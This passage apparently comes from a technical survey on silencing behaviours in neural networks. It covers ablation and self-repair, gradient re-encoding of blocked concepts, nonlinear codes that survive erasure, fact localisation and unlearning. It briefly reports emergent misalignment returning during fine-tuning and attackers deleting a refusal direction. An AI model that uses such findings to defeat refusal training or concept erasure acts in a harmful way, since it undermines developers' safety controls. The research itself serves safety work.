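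The error matters less when the question is only whether a component belongs on the list. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after partial repair. Borderline components and those with nearly complete backups are more likely to be missed. Comparing direct and total effects helps find them, since a component with a large direct effect and a small total effect probably has something compensating for it or cancelling it. The comparison misses components that work mainly by passing information to later layers, because their direct effect is small. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation fixed during the test.

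Ablating components together can expose a backup that single ablations miss. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour stops only when both are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found something similar in the models with two core neurons. At low doses, weakening both neurons moved the later directions by more than the sum of their separate effects, because each neuron had carried part of the signal when only the other was weakened. Testing every combination is impossible in a large network, so a developer needs other evidence, such as matching weights or a rising direct effect, to decide which components to test together.

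A component's output is also an unreliable guide to its effect on behaviour. Many of the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues picked for their truth-related vocabulary worked against the correct answer in the unedited model or had no measurable effect on it. A developer who silences a neuron because its output matches the unwanted behaviour may be silencing one that suppresses it, which would make the behaviour stronger.

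When a component is blocked during fine-tuning, this kind of compensation occurs in the first forward pass, before training has changed any weights. Training may then add further compensation by changing the weights.

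## How training moves a blocked concept elsewhere

While a concept is blocked, gradient descent tends to make weight changes that recover the performance lost to the block. Fel and colleagues analysed this algebraically in a simple network, then looked for the same pattern in an image model. They found that the concept can move to a new direction, fade from the activations, or survive in a nonlinear form that linear probes cannot detect.

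### Why the concept starts to return at once

Take a CV screener with two inputs, qualifications q and gender g. An encoder turns them into an activation W_q q + W_g g, where W_q and W_g are lists of weights. A fixed projection P then removes the gender direction v, and an output layer with weights w computes the score:

s = w·P(W_q q + W_g g)

Let y be the correct score, δ = s − y the error and ½δ² the loss. Raising one of the weights in W_g raises the score by g times the matching entry of Pw, which is the part of the output weights that the projection leaves in use. Averaged over applicants, the slope of the loss for W_g is therefore (Pw)E(δg), where E(δg) is the average of the error times gender. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way:

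rate of change of W_g = −(Pw)E(δg)

Pw has no component along v, so the part of W_g along v, which encodes gender, stays in the network unchanged. Training adds a new encoding of gender along Pw, the direction the output layer already uses for the qualifications.

The formula does not depend on how much gender information currently gets past the block, so the concept starts to return just as fast even if the projection removed it perfectly. The speed depends on the sizes of Pw and E(δg). Pw has to be fairly large, or the screener could not use the qualifications either. E(δg) is close to zero in a screener that has finished training, but it jumps when the block removes gender from the score, because every error then contains the missing gender term.

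### A worked example

Let q and g be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correct score be y = q + 0.5g. The trained encoder puts q in the first number of the activation and g in the second, and the output weights are (1, 0.5). Blocking the second number leaves the score s = q, so δ = s − y = −0.5g and E(δg) = −0.5.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the output weight on the first number stays at 1. One training step raises the weight that carries gender into the first number from 0 to 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The score is now short by 0.45g, so the next step adds 0.045. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and after n steps the coefficient of gender in the score is

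0.5(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Steps after the block | Gender coefficient with the block in place | Gender coefficient if the developer then removes the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 44 | 0.495 | 0.995 |

The encoding is frozen, so the second number still holds gender, and the output weight on it is still 0.5. Removing the projection therefore adds the old contribution to the new one, as the last column shows. After a long enough training run, a screener trained with the block and deployed without it would rely on gender twice as much as it did before the block was added.

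After ten steps the first number equals q + 0.33g, which combines the qualifications with the new encoding of gender. A developer who deletes that direction to remove gender therefore deletes the qualifications too.

### Stopping early

The example assumes that gender and qualifications are independent. If they are correlated, the screener can recover some of its lost accuracy by relying more on qualifications. Fel and colleagues solved a simplified version of this case, in which all the coefficients learn at the same fixed rate. During the recovery, the coefficients of gender and its correlate both rise quickly at first, and then weight slowly moves from the correlate back to gender. The second phase is slow because the two inputs are nearly identical, so the loss hardly depends on how the weight is divided between them.

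When the correlation is 0.95, a developer who stops between the two phases recovers about 98% of the loss that the block caused, while the model's reliance on the concept is only 53% of its original level. If the features were independent, reliance would be back to 86% at the same level of recovery. This advantage shrinks quickly as the correlation falls. The percentages also overstate the benefit in hiring, because an input that correlates 0.95 with gender is a stand-in for gender. The screener would respond less to gender itself and more to, say, a hobby that few men have.

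### Networks with many layers

If a developer projects a concept's direction out of a transformer's residual stream after layer 10, the gradients that favor rebuilding the concept flow back through the stream to every earlier layer. Any of those layers with access to the concept can start writing it along another direction that the later layers read.

Less of the old encoding stays frozen in a transformer than in the two-layer network. Only the final weight matrix of the last layer before the projection keeps its old weights along v, and the amount that layer writes along v can still drift as its other weights change. Later layers can also write the concept back into the residual stream along v, because the projection acts at a single point. Preventing that would require projecting after every later layer too. Attention can also bring the concept in from a different token.

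### Birds and their backgrounds

Fel and colleagues tested these predictions on the bird photographs described earlier, their own version of the standard Waterbirds benchmark. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test set showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds.

In this experiment, all of DINOv2's weights could change. Without any intervention, its worst-group accuracy was 51.6%, about chance. Adding a reliance penalty at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how reliance was measured. The background direction was recomputed every 100 steps in these runs.

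With the penalised direction held fixed instead, worst-group accuracy still rose, but the difference of means for the background turned away from that direction during training. It barely moved without a penalty, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the drift. The output had become insensitive to the background along the penalised direction, while the encoder began to encode it along another.

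Training rebuilds the background even though the birds alone could predict every label, because the background always matches the label in this training set. As long as the model is less than fully confident, its errors correlate with the label and therefore with the background. Under the formula, that correlation is enough for training to rebuild the background. The effect weakens as the model gets better at recognising the birds.

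### Recomputing the direction

A developer can keep penalizing the concept by recomputing its direction on the current model. Each recomputation moves the penalty onto the new encoding, but the model then loses the accuracy that encoding had recovered. Its errors correlate with the concept again, so training starts to re-encode the concept elsewhere.

How often the developer has to do this recomputation depends on how fast the concept regrows, which depends on the learning rate and on how much further the loss would fall without the penalty. Fel and colleagues compared intervals of 50, 500 and 5,000 steps in DINOv2, using the gradient × input penalty and ten runs at each interval. At 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first recomputation and stayed there. At longer intervals, the model's use of the background grew back between recomputations, and accuracy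 temporarily dropped further after each one.

Each reported curve covers five intervals, so the curves span 250 steps at the shortest setting and 25,000 at the longest. They show that frequent recomputation works well early on, but not whether it would keep working through a run a hundred times as long.

### When the encoder drops the concept

Recomputing the direction removes the easiest way to satisfy the penalty. The model can then satisfy it by no longer using the background, or the encoder can stop representing the background. Which of these happens depends partly on the penalty's formula.

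Under the gradient penalty, the average activations of the four groups (two kinds of bird on two backgrounds) moved but stayed apart, so the background could still be read from the activations. Gradient × input also falls when the encoder represents less of the background, and when training penalized this product instead, the averages for land and water backgrounds merged within each kind of bird.

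To check that this route was responsible, Fel and colleagues scaled the gradient that passes through h·v, the amount of background in the activation. With the scale at zero, the original direction still detected the background as well as it did without a penalty. Above a critical scale, detection along that direction collapsed abruptly. Stronger penalties lowered the critical scale.

A collapse along the original direction could also mean that the encoder had moved the background information to another direction, so newly trained probes give better evidence of erasure. In one set of DINOv2 runs with gradient × input, the AUROC of both linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84. The nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.02, which suggests that the encoder had destroyed information instead of hiding it in a nonlinear form. But 0.84 is still far above chance, so the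 encoder had erased only part of the information. In ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, a new linear probe could still detect the background throughout training with the same penalty. A developer therefore can't rely on the choice of penalty alone to erase a concept.

Erasers put less pressure on the encoder to drop the concept. Fel and colleagues also applied LEACE at the last layer and refitted it at every step. At the eraser's input, the background's difference of means kept 86% of its length in ResNet-50 and 90% in DINOv2. The eraser already prevented linear readers above it from detecting the background, so deleting the background in the layers below would not have lowered the loss. But the difference of means turned towards the direction that separates the two kinds of bird, as the two-layer result predicts. In DINOv2, the cosine between them rose from 0.04 to 0.39.

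### A code that linear probes cannot read

At layer 9 of DINOv2, with all the weights still training, LEACE left the background encoded in a nonlinear form. The original direction detected it with an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly trained linear probe with 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within the next two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

LEACE had made the average activation the same for land and water backgrounds. The activations still spread around that average in different directions for each background, and a nonlinear probe can use that difference. The reliance penalties, applied at the same layer, left the background readable along its original direction (AUROC of 0.98 or higher) and gave better worst-group accuracy than the erasers.

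A small example shows how such a code can arise. Let g be +1 for women and −1 for men, let q be +1 for experienced applicants and −1 for the rest, and let all four combinations be equally common. Two ReLU units compute

r₁ = ReLU(g + q) and r₂ = ReLU(g − q)

| Gender g | Experience q | (r₁, r₂) | After projecting out the gender direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
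| −1 | +1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The average is (1, 1) for women and (0, 0) for men, so the difference of means points along the diagonal. Projecting out that direction gives the last column, where both averages are (0, 0) and no linear probe can beat a constant guess. But the numbers still fully determine gender, since they are ±1 for every woman and 0 for every man. Another pair of ReLU units can compute the absolute value of the first number, which is 1 for women and 0 for men, so a linear probe can read gender again.

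The first number in the last column equals ½(q + gq). The projection removed g but left gq, the product of gender and experience. This product averages to zero for each gender because experienced and inexperienced applicants cancel out, so any method that only compares averages misses it. Fel and colleagues prove that a ReLU unit that reads two features together produces a compressed version of their product whatever its weights, so the code exists before anyone blocks a feature. In a small network with random, untrained weights, they projected out the unwanted feature, and a nonlinear probe could still predict 94% to 95% of that feature's variation.

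The layer-9 result shows that the background survived in a nonlinear form that later layers turned back into a linear one. It doesn't show that training created that form, because much of the code may have been present from the start. Fel and colleagues claim only that the information lies in the spread of the activations, not that DINOv2 uses exactly the product code.

### How a network learns to use the code

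Fel and colleagues' evidence that training can strengthen such a code comes from a small residual network with six legitimate inputs and one unwanted one. The network has one ReLU block below the projection and one above it. They trained it for 10,000 steps, blocked the unwanted feature, and trained it for 6,000 more. The best possible accuracy on the task was 79.2% with the unwanted feature and 60.8% without it.

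With a fixed projection, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the unwanted feature, and within 100 steps a linear probe could predict the feature perfectly. When the projection was recomputed every 20 steps, the network at first rebuilt a linear encoding after each recomputation and lost it at the next. Over several hundred steps, it shifted to a nonlinear encoding. By the end, a linear probe could predict only 12% to 27% of the feature's variation, even just before a recomputation, while a nonlinear probe could predict about 95%.

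To find out whether the network was still using the feature, they computed a fresh projection, applied it and measured accuracy straight away.

| Final state (five runs) | Accuracy after a fresh projection | Size of the nonlinear code relative to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed projection | 57–60% | 5–6% |
| Recomputed every 20 steps | 79% | 27–29% |
| Recomputed every 20 steps, no ReLU block above | 50–51% | 11–13% |

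Even when the projection was recomputed frequently, the network used the unwanted feature as well as it had before the block, through an encoding that the projection could not remove.

The bottom row shows that the network needs a nonlinear layer above the block to use the code. Without one, the output could not read the product, and the network did worse than one that never had the unwanted feature. Each linear re-encoding formed along the direction that carried the legitimate features, so each recomputed projection deleted some of those features too, until accuracy fell to chance. The network with a fixed projection showed the same overlap. During that network's first 1,000 steps, a fresh projection cut accuracy to between 42% and 56%, below the 60.8% achievable with the legitimate features alone.

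The nonlinear code grows slowly because two parts of the network have to change together. Strengthening the code barely lowers the loss until a later layer can read it, and learning to read it barely lowers the loss while the code is weak. A later layer can read the linear encoding from the start, so that encoding always grows first. Frequent recomputation keeps destroying the linear encoding, which gives the nonlinear code time to develop.

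It isn't clear, even for this small network, how frequent recomputing must be to produce the nonlinear code. In a single run of a similar set-up, recomputing every 10 steps or less led to the nonlinear code, and every 20 steps or more led to a linear encoding. But in the five runs above, every 20 steps was frequent enough to produce the nonlinear code.

Fel and colleagues report that no such code appeared when they refitted LEACE at the last layer of DINOv2. Their evidence is that a nonlinear probe beat a linear one by at most 0.004. This evidence is weak because they probed before the eraser acted, where the linear probe's AUROC was already above 0.96 and left little room for improvement.

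### When re-encoding should not occur

The rate formula has two factors, and training does not rebuild the concept if either is zero. E(δg) is zero if the errors do not correlate with the concept, so using the concept would not lower the training loss. For example, if hiring decisions were fair, training does not push a screener that has learned to predict them from qualifications to rebuild gender. Early in training, the screener may still rebuild gender for a while if gender correlates with qualifications that it has not yet learned to use.

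Whether training moves a blocked concept elsewhere depends on whether the training data rewards using it, not on whether the concept is relevant in the real world. The developers who most want to block a concept often have training data that rewards it.

Pw is zero if the output layer reads nothing from the remaining directions, but this is useless as a safeguard because the model can't do its task either. Freezing every layer below the block is more practical. The encoder then can't move the concept, although existing nonlinear traces can still pass through the block. With a frozen DINOv2, every reliance penalty that Fel and colleagues tried gave a worst-group accuracy above 94%, and the background stayed readable along its original direction. However, the frozen layers learn nothing from the new data.

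The same reasoning explains why the trainable encoder in Samanta and colleagues' autoencoders lost the unwanted feature, since no other output benefited from it. It also distinguishes preventative steering, which shrinks E(δg), from ablation, which enlarges it.

### How far the theory reaches towards language models

The exact result covers two linear layers. The version for residual networks allows any kind of layer, including attention, as long as each layer adds its output directly to the residual stream. However, it predicts where the new encoding will form by treating everything above the block as linear, which is accurate only for small changes. It therefore predicts the direction in which training first pushes the model, but not where a large model ends up after thousands of steps. Fel and colleagues note that a concept could also take forms they did not study, such as products of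 several features or a code spread over many layers or tokens.

The paper's experiments on language models agree only partly with the theory. The concept's direction moved, and a new linear probe could usually still read the concept. But in one setting the concept overlapped little with what the model was learning, and in another there was no clear sign of a nonlinear code. The paper leaves the question open for frontier models.

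Ustaomeroglu and Qu provide independent evidence. They penalized 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which prevented most emergent misalignment over one pass through the training data. When they trained for more passes with the same penalty, misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty strengths. They considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning during training, the layers after layer 20 might have learned to compensate for the penalty, or the layers up to layer 20 might have started using other features with the same effect.

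Misalignment also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer above the penalised one, so its return did not depend on changes to the later layers. In a model where it had returned, they replaced the layer-20 activation with the original model's for each token generated. The misaligned answers disappeared, with no increase in incoherence or refusals, so their cause was already present at layer 20. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched that layer again and found new features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment consistently lower.

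Re-encoding at or below the penalised layer fits all of this well. The evidence against a change in the features' meaning is weaker, since it consists of earlier research and a check that the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations accurately. The autoencoder could pass that check even if some features now played a different role.

The timing differs from the two-layer result, in which the concept begins to return at the first step. A likely reason is that the model could learn to give bad financial advice almost as well without the blocked features, so replacing them would have lowered the loss only slightly and training pushed only weakly toward it. This fits Ustaomeroglu and Qu's finding that the penalty raised the training loss only modestly.

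Re-encoding can also be useful. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, wanted chat models whose refusals do not depend on a single direction that an attacker can delete. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests while ablating the refusal direction at random layers and tokens. The models learned to refuse without that direction, and still refused when it was ablated throughout. On Llama 3, refusal still depended largely on the original direction after the same training without random ablation, and depended on it less as the direction was ablated more often during training. The data rewarded refusal, and the block covered only one route to it. Under the same conditions, a developer who wants to remove a behaviour should expect it to return.

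## Whether knowledge sits in one place

Before silencing a behaviour, a developer has to decide which part of the network is responsible for it. They might look for a part where a probe can read the relevant signal, where ablation changes the behaviour, or where editing the weights changes it. These tests can identify different parts.

Suppose a 28-layer model has to name the city where the Space Needle stands. Layer 5 adds 3 to the residual stream along a "Seattle" direction, and no other layer contributes. A probe can read the answer after every layer from 5 onwards, because what a layer writes stays in the stream. Layer 5 is the only layer whose ablation changes the answer. But an edit to almost any layer can change it. For example, layer 12 could be edited to subtract 3 along "Seattle" and add 3 along "Paris". The success of that edit would not show that layer 12 had stored the fact,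 and layer 5 would still be writing it. Real networks are harder to interpret, partly because self-repair can hide the effect of an ablation.

### Causal tracing and editing

Researchers use causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, to look for the layers that carry a fact. They run a prompt normally and save the activations, then run it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer predicts the answer. Then they repeat the noisy run with the saved outputs of a few neighbouring layers restored. In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, recovering half of the lost probability, those layers would have a tracing effect of 0.5.

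Meng and colleagues used the average results to choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly. For each fact they traced the MLP layers, then used ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one layer, to try to make the model give a chosen false answer. They repeated this at nine layers. An edit's score was the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase, so raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

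Larger tracing effects generally did not predict more successful edits, although they should have if the best place to edit a fact were the place where the model carries it. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

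Those figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues' other experiments had more room for an effect. They tried four editing methods and several goals, including erasing a fact by making the correct answer less likely, which is closest to silencing. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in these experiments, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

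Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Because information builds up in the residual stream, an edit to one layer can override what several others have written. They conclude only that tracing provides different information from what an editor needs, not that it is wrong. Their evidence comes from testing two older models on short English prompts about simple facts, so it may not apply to skills or habits such as flattery.

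### Does localisation help unlearning?

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) later tested the same assumption with a different kind of edit, adapting alignment training to search for the best edit at a given set of attention heads. In its main example, the usual evidence for localisation looked strong, but the best edits to randomly chosen heads could work as well as edits to the heads identified by localisation. A developer who silences a component and sees a behaviour stop therefore needs to compare this with the effect of silencing other components before concluding that the behaviour was located there.

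In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments to test whether updating particular weights causes a model to lose the targeted knowledge. They found that unlearning does not require changing any fixed set of weights.

Other results favour localisation. Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, choose the weights most critical to the examples they want to remove, then fine-tune only those weights on the data they want to keep. Across several datasets, this gave a better trade-off between unlearning and accuracy than earlier methods. This result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding, since some sets of weights may be better to update than others even if none of them is the only place the knowledge is stored.

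The choice of localisation method may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the later ones that extract the answer. Methods that trace the output can select the extraction stage. If a developer blocks only that stage, the fact is still in the residual stream, and an attacker may find another way to extract it. The paper therefore proposes editing the lookup stage. In the Space Needle example, this would mean changing layer 5 instead of overriding its output at layer 12.

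In an ordinarily trained model, nobody knows for certain where the knowledge is, so it is hard to tell whether a localisation method failed or whether there was no single location to find. Researchers can instead choose the location in advance and train the model to use it.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which data. During training, they replace an activation a with

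x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where "stop" leaves the value unchanged but tells the backward pass to treat it as a constant. The mask m depends on the data. If a is 5, x is 5 whatever the mask, so the forward pass is the same as usual. With m = 1 the gradient passes through normally, and with m = 0 it is blocked. To confine virology to a few neurons, a developer sets m to 1 for those neurons and 0 for their neighbours whenever the model is learning from virology text. All other text trains the whole network.

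One unlearning procedure is to add extra neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch while routing the unwanted material to those neurons, and then delete the neurons. A little fine-tuning on ordinary text repairs the damage from the deletion.

The first test used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The aim was to remove the model's ability to handle stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When only some of these stories had labels, routing removed more of this ability than data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. But routing also made the model worse on other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust to retraining.

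The likely reason is what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help predict unlabelled forest stories. The model then makes fewer errors on those stories, so other neurons are under less pressure to learn about forests. Preventative steering works in the same way.

Absorption can extend well beyond the labels. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed only the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had never routed.

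### The virology test

The largest test in the paper used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers. After training, they ablated those dimensions and fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps. To see how easily the knowledge came back, they then retrained the model for 20 steps on two examples of the target text, from the biology part of WMDP, and recorded the lowest loss it reached.

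| Text | Loss before ablation | After ablation | After fine-tuning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target biology text | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Same text without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

A rise of 0.182 means the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by about 17% on a typical token. On general text, the final rise of 0.032 corresponds to a fall of about 3%. The second row shows that the effect extended beyond the routed words.

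Ablation alone, however, raised the loss on general text more than on the target text. The increase was larger on the target text only after 32 steps of repair training. Those steps used general text, so they would be expected to restore general ability first, which may explain part of the gap. They also reversed most of the initial increase on the target text. The test supports partial localisation at this scale, but the model clearly also used the reserved dimensions for general text.

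Cloud and colleagues also tried routing on behaviour. They trained an agent to walk to either a diamond or a ghost on a small grid, where only some episodes revealed which one it had reached. Labelled episodes updated a separate module for each goal, and the researchers then steered the agent by using only the diamond module. With labels available for 5% of squares, routing did about as well as other methods with six times as many. The method works only if the agent still behaves coherently without the other module, which may not be possible for more complicated behaviour.

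### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made two changes to this procedure. First, they block updates to the weights instead of blocking gradients at activations. Blocking at an activation disturbs training because it also cuts off the gradient to everything below it, and it still lets the unwanted text update some of the shared weights. Second, they train the rest of the network to work without the reserved part.

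| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | Normal | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other material | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Normal | All weights |

When training ends, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The network has already been trained in that state, so it should lose less general ability than in the virology test.

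### Removing Spanish

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. They aimed to remove Spanish from the model. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons.

With perfect labels, leaving out the Spanish stories is the ideal solution, so the researchers hid some of the labels. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the masked model had higher Spanish loss than a model trained on filtered data, for any given level of English. Its English was somewhat worse at the end of training, about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of its run.

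Shilov and colleagues measured how much Spanish still reached the shared weights. They trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and looked for the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the masked model. In one run, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but was no better at Spanish than an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage is the second number divided by the first, about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, whereas a filtered model has a leakage of 100% by definition.

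Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging but covers a narrow range. The leakage figures may also be too low. In the main experiments, the researchers retrained one bias per token before measuring loss, because ablation can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to words it could still predict. They didn't do this when measuring leakage, and Samanta and colleagues' autoencoders showed that a single bias can hide a lot.

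Gradients gave more direct evidence of absorption. When the researchers fed the trained model Spanish text with no masking, most of the relative change was in the reserved weights.

### Removing biology

In the second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so biology in articles about other topics, such as medicine, was often unlabelled. They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter left out only biology articles, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained all the models for the same number of steps.

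The researchers converted the losses into compute penalties to make them easier to interpret. A penalty of 38% means that the model has the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (higher = more removed) | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

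Masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept far more of the neighbouring subjects. Compared with the weak filter, it removed three or four points more biology but lost 31 points on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The filtered models were better than an ordinary one on general knowledge because they saw more general text in place of what the filters removed. Shilov and colleagues put masking's penalty on general knowledge at 5% in one place and 6% in another. The original form of gradient routing had a much larger penalty in this set-up. Its final losses were similar to those the weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

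They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. The masked model took 350 steps, or 92 million biology tokens. The model trained with the strict filter also took 350 steps, and the one trained with the weak filter took 325. A model that had learned biology normally and then unlearned it by representation misdirection took only 50. The models trained with filters had never trained on the labelled biology articles, so if the masked model had kept much hidden biology, it should have relearned the subject faster than they did.

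A model that is worse at everything might also relearn slowly. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general knowledge was as weak as the masked model's. Masking was still about as resistant to relearning as the weak filter, but the masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

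In the main configuration, the method worked largely by preventing the model from learning biology in the first place. The compute penalty in biology was already 85% before ablation, because the reserved weights were too few, or too isolated, to learn the subject well. Relaxing the masking and reserving more neurons lowered the penalty before ablation to 30%, but ablation then raised it only to 88%, less than either filter achieved. A developer who wants one version of a model with the knowledge and another without it therefore has to compromise between how well the first version learns the subject and how thoroughly the second loses it.

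### Keeping other concepts out

The reserved part must also contain nothing else the model needs. Fraser and Wielopolski showed this with sparse concept anchoring, the method behind the colour autoencoder described earlier. During training, they pulled labelled examples of red towards a chosen dimension of the activation. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label. After training, they deleted red by zeroing every weight that writes to or reads from that dimension.

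In the first version, the deletion removed both red and its opposite, cyan, raising reconstruction error by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. The second version added a penalty that pushed all colours away from the dimension early in training, then let red back in. In this version, the deletion raised the error by 0.34 for red and 0.00 for cyan. Random guessing would give an error of about a third, so the deletion had removed red.

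Attracting red to the dimension had not stopped other colours from using it. Reserving the dimension for red solves this, but leaves the network one fewer dimension for everything else. Fraser and Wielopolski gave the second network five dimensions instead of four and an extra hidden layer in each half, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. They also report the best of 60 training runs for each version, and the selectivity of deletion varied considerably between runs. They note that in a transformer, information might bypass an anchored dimension through the residual stream.

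### Separation and collateral damage

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether separating two kinds of knowledge makes one easier to remove. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on the Wikipedia data, using selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. The longer they used it, the further apart the activations for biology and for other subjects became. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model instead of deleting the reserved weights. The methods used no information about how the model had been trained.

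Wybitul and colleagues compared the damage to other subjects at the point where each model's biology loss had risen by 0.4. With two of the unlearning methods, the most separated models suffered about a quarter as much damage as the model trained without masking. With the third, which pushes all the weights away from their original values, the damage was only 1.3 times smaller and the error ranges overlapped. The result is consistent with the geometry of overlapping directions, and the comparison holds the data and the unlearning method fixed. They acknowledge that the change in training may have altered more than the separation.

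### Larger models and missing labels

All these methods need labels before or during training, and most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those in current use. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) used the largest models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It applied gradient masks after the models' main training, while they trained further on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. The people were split into six groups, and each group's details could update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The models memorised many of the details, and their scores on general tests barely changed.

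Because the researchers knew which weights stored the details, they could check whether unlearning methods changed those weights. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods had an AUROC of 0.515, hardly better than chance, although it suppressed the addresses almost completely. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915, mainly because it could not change any others.

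In the more informative test, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on questions about other people, then asked 200 times for each of 100 people's details to see whether the details resurfaced. Both models leaked the fewest email addresses after unlearning with the method that was given the location. For numerical details, the best existing method prevented leaks just as well, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with another method. Knowing the location helped in some cases but was not always necessary.

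*LACUNA* shows that masks can direct new facts to chosen weights in a model with 7 billion parameters. It does not show that a developer could simply delete those weights, because they were also trained on ordinary text. It also does not localise anything the model knew before the masked training began.

The need for labels partly favours these methods, because their main advantage over filtering is that they tolerate missing labels. Good labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Their Spanish experiment was an easy test of this tolerance, though, because the unlabelled stories were the same kind of text as the labelled ones. Real labelling errors are more likely to affect unusual or disguised material, which the reserved weights may not absorb as well.

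A developer also has to know in advance what to label. This is feasible for virology or a list of personal details, but much harder for emergent misalignment, where no particular documents contain the behaviour to be removed.

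## Whether the behaviour returns after further training

Developers often train a model again after silencing part of it, and if they release the weights, other people can too. The behaviour may then return because the new data teaches it (relearning) or because it remained in the weights and the training brings it back (resurfacing).

### Retraining after pruning

In the pruning experiments described earlier, Lo and colleagues fine-tuned each model to recognise names for three epochs (passes through the data), zeroed the half of its neurons most associated with place names, then retrained it on the same task. For comparison, they also zeroed a random half of the neurons in DistilGPT2. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

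| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Retrained for 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
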